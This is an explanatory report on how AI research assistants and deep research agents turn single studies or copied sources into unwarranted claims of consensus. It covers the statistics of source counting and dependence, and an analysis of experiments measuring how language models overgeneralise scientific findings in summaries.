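# How language models overgeneralise from single sources to claims of consensus in research assistance

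## What a claim of consensus asserts, and how an AI research assistant arrives at one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next from the text so far. Companies build these models into research assistants, which in this report means software that finds sources on a question, reads them and summarises them in an answer. The more elaborate ones, called deep research agents, plan their own searches, read over many steps and return a long report with citations. People use research assistants to learn what is known about a medicine, a policy or a technical method. The answers often contain claims of consensus, which are statements that most experts agree on something or that the evidence as a whole points one way. Sometimes such a claim rests on a single study or article. The assistant has then overgeneralised, meaning that its claim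 has a wider scope (covers more people, conditions, times or sources) than its sources support.

Suppose researchers run a trial with 120 adults and find that a supplement improved their sleep. A user asks a research assistant whether the supplement works. The assistant finds and reads the trial report, then writes that "experts agree that the supplement improves sleep". Even if the trial was excellent and the supplement works, the assistant has no grounds for claiming that experts agree, because the researchers did not ask any experts what they thought.

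### From one trial to what experts believe

The way from the trial to the assistant's sentence passes through four statements, and each needs its own kind of support.

| Statement | What could support it |
|---|---|
| In this trial, the supplement improved sleep. | The report of the trial |
| The supplement improves sleep in adults generally. | Trials in varied groups of adults, or a trial whose participants resemble adults at large |
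| The body of evidence shows that the supplement improves sleep. | A systematic review, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question by a stated method and weigh them together |
| Most sleep experts believe that the supplement improves sleep. | A survey of experts or, in part, a guideline that a panel of specialists has drawn up |

To get from the 120 adults to adults in general, one has to assume that the 120 resemble the rest in whatever affects the result. Suppose the team recruited all of them at a sleep clinic. The result might then not carry over to people who already sleep tolerably well. (Chance also has some room in a sample of 120, and one can calculate how much.)

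Changes in wording alone can lead a reader across this gap unnoticed. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe three such changes. The first is the use of a generic, a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". "The supplement improves sleep" is a generic, and it doesn't specify whether the supplement improves sleep for some adults, most of them or all. The second is a change of tense. Replacing "improved" with "improves" extends the result from the people in the trial to people now. The third is turning a description into advice, such as "adults who sleep badly should take the supplement", which the researchers may have deliberately avoided giving because their evidence was too weak.

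Science depends on generalising, and Peters and Chin-Yee do not object to it as such. They grant that generics can make a finding easier for lay readers to understand. When they tested models on summaries, they compared each summary with the original text and did not assess whether the evidence warranted the researchers' own generalisations. A summary can therefore be true and still overgeneralise, for instance if forty other trials found the same thing, because its claim goes beyond the text it is based on.

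Those other trials belong to the body of evidence, meaning all the studies or reports that bear on a question, whether or not the assistant retrieved them. One study can be sound and still give a poor picture of the whole. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found an example when they re-examined an older collection of scientific claims for *DeepFact*, a study of how to check the reports of deep research agents. The collection counted as true the claim that ADHD medicines do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Earlier work, including a 2011 study, had found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The 2011 result need not be wrong, since the earlier work looked at serious acute events and the later studies at a broader range of disease, but it is no longer enough to support an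 unqualified statement about the drugs' safety.

Counting sources helps only if they are independent, meaning that the information in each was gathered separately, so an error in one does not carry over to another. If the user's question brings up the trial report, a press release from the university and eight news articles about the press release, those ten pages cover only one trial. The press release and the articles are copies, meaning that they repeat an earlier report, word for word or reworded, and add no newly gathered information. We can calculate how much ten such pages are worth compared with ten separate trials.

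Scholarly papers also copy claims from one another. In one case from Huang and colleagues, a deep research agent wrote that some researchers propose training dedicated models to score long texts. An automatic checker approved the sentence because the cited paper attributed such a proposal to another group. The human annotator checked that group's own work and found that they had trained no such model and had used existing language models as judges, so the cited paper had added a citation for the claim but no evidence.

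What experts believe is a separate question from what trials show. Experts may distrust a run of positive trials because they see the same weakness in all of them, or may form a view from physiology before anyone has run a trial. Surveys can measure these beliefs, though the results depend on whom the surveyors asked and how they worded the question. A guideline is narrower evidence because it records what one panel was ready to recommend, and panels weigh harms and costs as well as whether a treatment works. An assistant will also often find study introductions in which the researchers remark that most clinicians favour some treatment. Such a remark is weaker evidence because it is one team's impression of its own field.

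A claim about a field can go wrong even when it doesn't mention experts. One of the reports that Huang and colleagues collected called reinforcement learning (a method in which a program learns by trial and error) "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The annotator checked the claim against recent literature surveys and judged it "inconclusive". The surveys credited the method with real strengths, but other methods and hybrids were still widely recognised as the state of the art, and few studies had compared the approaches directly. No single paper on reinforcement learning could have settled the matter, however good its results, because "most promising" ranks the method against everything else in the field.

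### Where qualifiers and source counts go missing

The assistant's work has roughly five stages: search, selection, reading, synthesis and writing, though researchers divide it differently. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe agents that plan, execute, synthesise and review, while *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) treats retrieval alone as a loop that runs from acquiring material to verifying it. However the work is divided, a detail lost early is hard to recover later.

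**Search.** The assistant turns the question into queries, fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This is called retrieval. Many systems convert texts into lists of numbers and rank documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. Rasheed and colleagues point out that this measures whether a document is on the same topic, not whether it supports the claim. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention X and Y, whether their authors confirmed the effect, refuted it or studied something else. Their position paper argues from how the method works and does not measure how often this would happen in the supplement example. It also describes how the AI Scientist, an automated research system, presented a standard training technique as a new idea, which Rasheed and colleagues attribute to keyword searches that failed to connect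 equivalent terms. Similarly, a search for the supplement could miss a trial that failed to find an effect if its authors used the chemical name.

**Selection.** The assistant keeps only some of the documents it finds, and its choice can vary greatly between runs. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial deep research agent the same prompt ten times and compared the runs by Jaccard overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median for cited web addresses was just over 0.01, about what two lists of fifty addresses would score if they had one address in common. The organisations, AI models and other things mentioned in the reports overlapped more, at about 0.12, and new ones were still appearing in the tenth run.

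The low figure comes from one agent, and it does not mean that the ten reports contradicted each other, because different web addresses can lead to the same information. But it does make "the literature agrees" a bold claim after one run, because the sources found are one sample from a much larger pool.

When an assistant reads dozens of documents, it often condenses each into notes. These notes can leave out details such as "120 adults", the length of the trial and the sleep clinic. Huang and colleagues built a checking agent that summarises each document, then checks the full text with follow-up questions to recover details the summary omitted. They also wrote a test sentence to imitate this loss of detail. A study of 245 people learning a language on Duolingo had found that perseverance, motivation and age were among the factors associated with better listening scores. In the altered sentence,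 perseverance was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence. Huang and colleagues call this "conditional collapse".

**Synthesis.** The assistant now combines its notes, and at this step it can most easily lose track of how many sources it has. Notes on the trial report, its press release and a news article about the trial look like three findings in favour, and "a study" becomes "studies". Huang and colleagues' list of errors in deep research reports includes omitted counter-evidence, the blending of different studies into one story, and "single-study certainty", their term for drawing a general truth from one small study. In the reports they tested, 27.0% of the claims they had not altered were unsupported. That figure covers errors of every kind, and they deliberately picked important and risky claims, so it does not show how often assistants invent agreement.

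Some agents review their draft before delivering it. Rasheed and colleagues doubt that this helps much with gaps in the evidence, because the reviewing program often works from the same material as the writing program. When it does, it can detect a paragraph that contradicts the notes, but not the four trials that the search never found. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) likewise traces failures in six agents partly to early errors that spread into later steps and partly to an "anchor effect", although its test questions were chosen to bring out such failures.

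**Writing.** The last step is to word the claim, and stock phrases such as "research shows" and "experts agree" are easy to use. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, as quoted in the blog post *wikipedia how to spot ai generated writing*, warns that chatbots may "present views from one or two sources as widely held", or mention several "scholars" while citing one person. The page's explanation is that models tend towards what is statistically common, so they replace specific, unusual facts with generic statements that would fit many subjects. The page collects editors' observations, and the wider community of editors has not reviewed it, so it is good evidence that the pattern occurs but doesn't show how often.

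### A real source, correctly reported

A reader who checked the citation in the supplement example would find nothing wrong, because the trial exists, the reference leads to it, and the supplement did improve sleep in it. People who worry about AI and citations mostly worry about invented ones, which these checks would catch.

The failure here is in citation support, which is whether the cited source backs the exact claim attached to it. A source can exist and be on topic without backing the claim. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a post by an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, reports that the sources cited in chatbot text often do not contain the claim. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what an agent did, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that influenced an answer from evidence that supports it. They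 use "attributable hallucination" for text that a model derived from a document that does not support it. The trial influenced the sentence about experts but does not support it.

A check of citation support would therefore catch the assistant's sentence if the citation leads to the trial report, but not if it leads to a news article whose author wrote that experts agree. Huang and colleagues object to citation checks in general because the checks conflate "supported by a text" with "supported by scientific consensus", although the cited text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

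Expert readers are an unreliable safeguard against errors. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral students to judge claims in reports on their own specialties, and hid among them test claims with known answers, most of which contained a deliberate error. Without help, the students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

### False balance

An assistant that added doubt to every claim would overstate consensus less often, but it would more often commit the opposite error, false balance, by presenting settled questions as if they were open. An assistant that writes "researchers remain divided over whether smoking causes lung cancer" misinforms its user at least as badly as one that invents agreement about a supplement.

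Assistants also tend to hedge the wrong part of a claim. "Experts generally agree that the supplement may improve sleep" is softer than the original sentence, but it is still a statement about experts for which the assistant has no source. Narrowing the scope fixes this. "One trial of 120 adults found that the supplement improved sleep" stays within what the team found and needs no hedge. For smoking and lung cancer, a claim of consensus is correct. To tell the two cases apart, an assistant needs evidence about the field beyond the article it is reading.

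## How much one source, several sources or copied sources can show

An assistant that has read ten sources and found no disagreement among them has learned something about the field. One can calculate how much, but the result depends mostly on what one assumes about where the sources came from.

### When every source agrees

Suppose someone draws sources at random from everything written about the sleep supplement, and every one of them favours it. Let d be the share of all sources that disagree. A random source agrees with probability 1 − d, so n of them all agree with probability (1 − d)^n. The larger d is, the less likely an unbroken run of agreement becomes. The 95% upper limit on d is the value at which the probability of such a run has fallen to 5%:

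d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With one favourable source, the upper limit on the share of the literature that disagrees with it is 95%, or nineteen sources in twenty. Three unanimous sources lower the limit to 63% and ten lower it to 26%, but it takes 59 to get under 5%. Five are enough to support a claim that "most" sources agree, since they lower the limit to 45%.

Medical statisticians use the same calculation for complications that nobody has seen yet, usually in the approximate form 3/n, which is close enough once n passes 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues call it "premature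 or even irresponsible" to declare an operation the method of choice based on single studies like these.

Going from "no source in the sample disagrees" to "no source disagrees" is harder still. *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample* (Wright, 1990) shows that confidence in the second statement cannot exceed the fraction of the population sampled. If forty trials exist and the assistant has read a random ten, its confidence can be at most 25%, because a sample of that size would miss a single dissenting trial three times out of four.

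The upper limit is a worst case and leaves out anything the reader already knew. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior (a starting estimate made before seeing the data), but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. After ten observations without an exception, priors meant to carry little or no information gave 95% upper limits from almost zero to 24%. They prefer a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent, which caused reactions in 15 patients out of 10,000, gives 0.11%. Someone who already knows the research on smoking and lung cancer likewise needs few new sources to be confident of agreement.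 The 3/n rule is a fairer standard for an assistant that has only its search results.

Search results are not a random sample, because the ranking depends on the query. A search for "supplement improves sleep" may favour texts whose authors believe that it does. Some trials are also never published, often because the result was disappointing. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that selective reporting can make even a formal pooling of studies seriously misleading.

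A small bias towards sources that agree can greatly weaken the evidence from unanimous search results. Suppose a search is five times as likely to return a source that agrees as one that disagrees. Ten unanimous results then leave the upper limit on disagreement in the whole literature at 64%, instead of the 26% for a random sample, and 59 results leave it at about 21%. The factor of five is made up for illustration, and in practice nobody knows the real one. If the dissenting trials are unpublished, no number of search results will reveal them. So I'd treat the figures for random samples as the most that a run of agreeing results could show.

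### Copies and independent reports

Whether the supplement works is a separate question from how many sources report that it does, and answering it requires Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule takes the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence and multiplies them by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

When reports are right 65% of the time, whichever answer is correct, a favourable report is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, one favourable report raises the odds that it works to 1.86, a probability of 0.65. Three independent favourable reports multiply the odds by 1.86 three times, to about 6.4, a probability of 0.865. Ten independent favourable reports raise the probability to 0.998.

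An exact copy of a source adds no evidence. Once someone has read the original, a copy will favour the supplement whether or not the supplement works, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Three exact copies therefore leave the probability that the supplement works at 0.65, as do the trial report, the university's press release and eight news articles that repeat it. An assistant that treated those ten pages as ten separate trials would put that probability at 0.998.

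The claim's prior probability also matters. If a surprising claim has a prior probability of 10%, one report raises it to 17% and three independent reports raise it to 42%, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

These sums are easy for anyone who knows which reports are copies. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first analyst has examined the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three have relied on the same credit-rating report but give different arguments. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can in general distinguish the two situations, because identical reports can support different conclusions depending on where they came from. With the 65% reports, the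 right answer would be 0.865 if they were independent and 0.65 if they were copies.

To tell whether sources are independent, the assistant has to find out who gathered the data, which often means following the citations back to the original study. Comparing the wording is unreliable, because a journalist can reword a press release until no sentence matches, and two teams that ran separate trials may describe the same result in nearly the same words.

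### Partly dependent sources

Most sources are only partly independent of each other. For example, two teams might run separate trials of the supplement but measure sleep with the same flawed questionnaire, or two analysts might make different mistakes with the same dataset. In such cases the second source adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent one would.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much less. They treated each source as an estimate with an error and asked how many independent sources would give the same precision as a larger number of dependent ones. The answer is simplest when the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), all have the same variance σ² and have the same correlation ρ between every pair. The average of k such estimates has a variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.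 The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that k dependent ones are worth:

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Worth of 3 sources | Worth of 10 sources | Worth of 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
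| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sources with correlation ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent sources, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind will never bring the total above two. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". Even a correlation of 0.1, which a reader would hardly notice, limits the total to ten.

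ρ is the correlation between sources' errors, not a measure of how often the sources agree. Two excellent trials with nothing in common will usually agree because both are right, and that agreement is good evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence if an error in one source would probably have appeared in the other too.

The formula is exact only under the assumptions above, and it slightly overstates how much yes-or-no reports count for. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the yes-or-no case to score language models against exact answers. They use reports that are right 65% of the time, each a possibly garbled reading of a source that may itself be mistaken. If the errors are unrelated, three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports and raise the probability that they are right from 0.5 to 0.865. They count as 1.70 independent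 reports at a correlation of 0.3 (probability 0.74), 1.27 at 0.6 (0.69) and 1 if they are copies (0.65). At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as an independent one, and the third adds less than a fifth as much.

An assistant can rarely measure ρ. Bara points out that someone who learns that two reports share a source still doesn't know how strongly their errors are related, because that depends on how each author used the source. But a rough guess is still useful. If ρ is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, ten sources are equivalent to between 2.7 and 1.4 independent ones, so an assistant that treats them as ten independent sources is wrong for any ρ in that range.

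### Counting papers and pooling them

Suppose the sources are independent trials, and some favour the supplement while others don't. One way to combine them is to count the trials on each side, which reviewers call vote counting. In its usual form, a trial counts in favour only if its result is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing.

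Small trials often miss real effects. Suppose the supplement works, and each of five trials has a 40% chance of detecting it. The probability that at least three of them do is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

So about two times out of three, most of the trials will fail to detect a real effect. Running more trials of the same size makes this worse. The chance that most trials detect the effect falls to 21% with 15 trials and 15% with 25, because the share of significant results tends to get closer to 40% as trials are added. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, class vote counting as "unacceptable". They cite a general proof by Hedges and Vevea that the method's chance of detecting a real effect approaches zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect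 is at least moderate.

Counting studies as votes for or against an effect is misleading when "not significant" is read as "no effect". *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics text, gives a hypothetical example of three studies of ibuprofen for depressive symptoms, of which one is significant. A vote count would favour "no effect" by two to one, but all three studies estimate nearly the same benefit, around 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, so their results agree. In *The Vote Counting Trap*, Del Re simulates identical studies of one real effect, each with 68 participants. About half are non-significant, and a reader who saw five significant results and five non-significant ones would probably call the literature divided.

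Meta-analysis avoids this by combining the studies' estimates instead of their verdicts. Deeks and colleagues explain that reviewers take the size of the effect in each study and calculate a weighted average. In the most common version, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error (the typical size of its chance error), so a study with half the standard error gets four times the weight. In the five trials above, a 40% chance of detection means that the true effect is about 1.7 standard errors. Averaging five equal trials divides the standard error by the square root of five, so the same effect is now about 3.8 standard errors, and the pooled analysis would detect it about 97% of the time, compared with 32% for the count.

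That 97% holds only if the trials all estimate the same effect. If the supplement helps poor sleepers and does nothing for anyone else, the average effect across both groups is inaccurate for each. Deeks and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine how much the results vary between studies before trusting the average.

Pooling studies doesn't correct a biased sample of them either. If 200 teams test a useless supplement, about 2.5% of them, or five teams, will find a significant benefit by chance alone. If only those five publish, every published trial will report a benefit, and a meta-analysis of those trials will find one too.

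Reviewers can count studies by ignoring significance and asking only whether each estimate points towards benefit or harm. McKenzie and Brennan accept this when the studies report too little for a meta-analysis, but it doesn't show how large the effect is and treats a trial of 30 people like a trial of 3,000. They also point out that phrases such as "most studies found" are vote counts, made informally and often without the writer realising it. Readers can't tell what the writer counted as a vote. Readers have the same problem with research assistants that show a tally of papers for and against a claim.

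### Experts who share their evidence, and reviews that combine it

Experts can agree almost unanimously on a claim even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a pollster picks 59 sleep specialists at random and all of them say that the supplement works. The upper limit on dissent is then just under 5%, so "nearly all specialists agree" is a fair summary. But if all 59 formed their opinion by reading one report that is right 65% of the time, and know nothing else relevant, the probability that the supplement works is still only 0.65. Bara cites a jury model by Dietrich and List that shows the same problem. Under a well-known theorem, a large jury of independent, fairly reliable voters is almost certain to be right, but this can fail when every juror has seen the same evidence, because that evidence can mislead even the most competent jurors.

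Evidence can also be strong before there is any consensus. On the same assumptions, ten independent reports in favour of the supplement would justify 99.8% confidence in it, even if no specialist had read them yet.

A single source can sometimes support a claim about many studies. An assistant that cites only a systematic review of forty trials can properly write that the trials taken together favour the supplement, provided that the review is sound and reached that conclusion. The 95% limit for a single source doesn't apply to the trials in the review, because the reviewers have already found and weighed them. A review can also support a broad claim better than any one trial can, since Deeks and colleagues note that trials with different kinds of participants let reviewers check whether an effect holds across those groups.

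How far the assistant can rely on the review depends on how thorough the search was, how good the trials were and how many have appeared since. The assistant also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it reads the review and then six of its forty trials, it has seven documents but no additional trials.

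## Experiments in which models summarise a single study

The calculations in the last section assume that an assistant reports each source correctly. Peters and Chin-Yee tested that assumption by giving models one scientific text at a time and asking for a summary. The model doesn't have to search or choose between documents, so if a summary makes a broader claim than the text, the model broadened it while summarising.

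### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Testing began in January 2024 with four models that were popular at the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, LLaMA 2 70B from Meta and Claude 2 from Anthropic. Six newer models were added in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full articles reporting clinical studies.

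Two coders then read every original text and summary, and marked each as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one generic, present-tense finding or recommendation.

- **Generic.** In one trial, patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis developed more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations.
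- **Present tense.** Researchers reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In the summary by GPT-3.5 Turbo, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **Recommendation.** Another team wrote that their results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients.

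To check the coding, a third researcher applied the same rules to 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Other people can therefore apply the rules and get much the same results, whether or not the rules are the right ones.

### What the odds ratios mean

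Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked GPT-4 Turbo for summaries, 141 of the 200 contained one. They report such comparisons as odds ratios. The odds are the number of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without, which is 108/92, or about 1.17, for the abstracts and 141/59, or about 2.39, for the summaries. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.0.

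There were 141 generalised summaries against 108, which is 31% more rather than twice as many. Odds grow faster than counts, and the gap between the two becomes very large when nearly every summary is generalised.

The published odds ratios come from a regression that accounts for the wording of the request, the model's settings and repeated tests. For all ten models combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. For individual models, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 39. The table shows these ratios beside the raw counts for the 100 medical abstracts, the only ones the newer models summarised.

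| Text | Generalised, plain request (of 100) | Generalised, request for accuracy (of 100) | Odds ratio against abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | 2.3 |
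| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 | 39 |

LLaMA 3.3 wrote 89 summaries with generalised conclusions, about four and a half times as many as the 20 abstracts that had them, and its odds ratio is 39. Peters and Chin-Yee use the phrase "times more likely" for odds ratios like this one, which makes them easy to misread as ratios of counts. Since 20 of the 100 abstracts had generalised conclusions, no model could have produced more than five times as many.

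Nearly all the widened conclusions were in summaries of medical abstracts. Of GPT-4 Turbo's 33 extra generalised summaries, 30 were medical. If 20 of the medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, then 88 of the 100 from the general journals did, which left only 12 for a model to widen. The experiment is therefore a good test of how models summarise cautiously worded clinical abstracts but a poor one for psychology papers, whose authors had mostly generalised already.

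Errors in the opposite direction were rare. Given a plain request, ChatGPT-4o widened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 3, while LLaMA 3.3 widened 71 and narrowed 2. If the models were only being careless with tense and quantifiers, I'd expect the two kinds of error to be closer in number. Few of the overgeneralisations were added recommendations. Each of the four older models added them to between 3 and 6 of its 200 summaries, whereas GPT-4 Turbo turned a more limited statement into a generic in 51.

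### The Claude models and the significance threshold

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science. The counts support this for Claude 2, which generalised in 19 summaries, compared with 20 abstracts that did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 summaries, twice as many. The p-value for that difference was 0.064, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. Concluding from this that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't widen findings would repeat the mistake made in vote counting, where "not significant" is read as "no effect".

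ChatGPT-4.5 generalised in 41 summaries, one more than Claude 3.7, with a p-value of 0.047. The published paper lists it among six models that generalised significantly more than the abstracts. But because they were making several comparisons, Peters and Chin-Yee had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis, which only the other five models meet. The safest reading of the table is that Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4.5 performed about equally, somewhere between Claude 2 and ChatGPT-4o.

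They also conclude that newer models did worse. This mostly holds within each company's range: the count rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA models, from 50 to 65 between GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, and from 19 to 31 to 40 across the three Claude models. ChatGPT-4.5 is the exception. The claim is weaker for the whole group, since DeepSeek, given a plain request, generalised slightly less often than GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA 2 had a year earlier.

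### Summaries by experts

Each of the 100 full articles also had a summary by a specialist in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The odds varied widely between the models in that average. They were about twice the experts' odds in one set of GPT-4 Turbo summaries, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and that a university press office, which has reasons to make research sound exciting, might widen findings more than these specialists do.

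### Asking for accuracy, and lowering the temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee found that models generalised more when asked to be accurate. With a request that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times those with a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek changed most, from 46 generalised summaries to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. Asking the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, which had helped on other tasks, made no significant difference overall.

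Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because they are trying not to, but they did not test this and advise caution about the comparison. A simpler possibility is that the request doesn't mention overgeneralisation. "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" may not be inaccurate, so an instruction to avoid inaccuracies gives a model no reason to write "was" or to keep the 90 days. The experiment did not test requests for the past tense, the number of participants and the length of the study. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to users' requests telling the model to use the past tense, but they did not try it.

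Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had a larger effect. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, which is widely assumed to be near ChatGPT's default. When generalised summaries are common, a 76% cut in the odds reduces their number by less than 76%. A model that generalised half its summaries at 0.7 would generalise about 19% at 0, and one that generalised 89% would generalise about 66%.

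The improvement at lower temperature suggests that the most likely wording often stayed close to the source and that random choices led away from it. This was not guaranteed, because at temperature 0 a model picks the most likely next word at each step, and if that word were usually the present-tense "is", a lower temperature would make the error more consistent. Only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries used temperature 0, however, and people who use a chatbot through its website generally can't change the setting. Drawing several answers and comparing them is a different remedy, which has been tested in separate trials.

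### Does a wider summary misinform anyone?

The coding rules count an overgeneralised summary once, whether the change is mild or serious. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept both the adults with obesity and the comparison. Few readers would be misled. In another study, young people with type 2 diabetes took dulaglutide weekly at one of two doses. The drug controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. That summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety that was not in the researchers' conclusion.

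Longer summaries also have more chances to be counted as generalised, because a text needs only one generalised conclusion to count. The regressions adjusted for the request, the temperature and repeated tests, but not for length.

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch raises the more basic objection that abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and that scientists routinely generalise much further in the discussion sections of the same papers. He places summaries between the two, because readers expect them to explain what a finding means. If the abstract is the standard, any such explanation counts as an error. He concludes that the study measures fidelity to a text and can't separate exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

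Grawitch is right about what the study measures, and Peters and Chin-Yee say they did not judge whether a generalisation was warranted. But their expert summaries answer part of his objection. If summarising a study for readers required wider claims, the *Journal Watch* experts would have made them too, and the test did not show that they did so more often than the articles. Grawitch anticipates this point and argues that summaries for clinicians are a narrow genre. That is fair, but it is also the genre in which a mistake about dulaglutide could harm someone. The models also went beyond the full articles, which include the discussion sections he has in mind. The odds of wider claims were 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles.

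How much it matters that a summary keeps a study's limits depends on the question. Someone who asks what a trial found needs those limits, so leaving them out makes the answer worse. If the question is whether dulaglutide works, the user wants a general answer, and an assistant may give one if it has evidence from other trials, which a single abstract does not provide.

People also widen findings, as a Utrecht University press release about the study shows. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the increase in generalised conclusions over the abstracts for LLaMA 3.3 when asked for accuracy. Nobody had checked whether the conclusions were inaccurate.

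The experiment also did not measure claims of consensus. The coders looked at how a summary stated one study's results and did not record phrases such as "research shows" or "experts agree". In the sleep supplement example, the results cover the change from "improved sleep in this trial" to "improves sleep", but not the later change to a claim about what the field believes. Each model summarised its text only once, whereas an agent that passes its notes from stage to stage has further chances to lose a qualifier.

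The ten models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and it is unclear whether those in use in late 2026 overgeneralise findings as often. Grawitch tried the three requests on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they did not reliably overgeneralise. He calls this result anecdotal, and it rests on a single article. The counts in the table show that capable models can overgeneralise, but they don't give a rate for any current model.

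### How readers and models interpret generics

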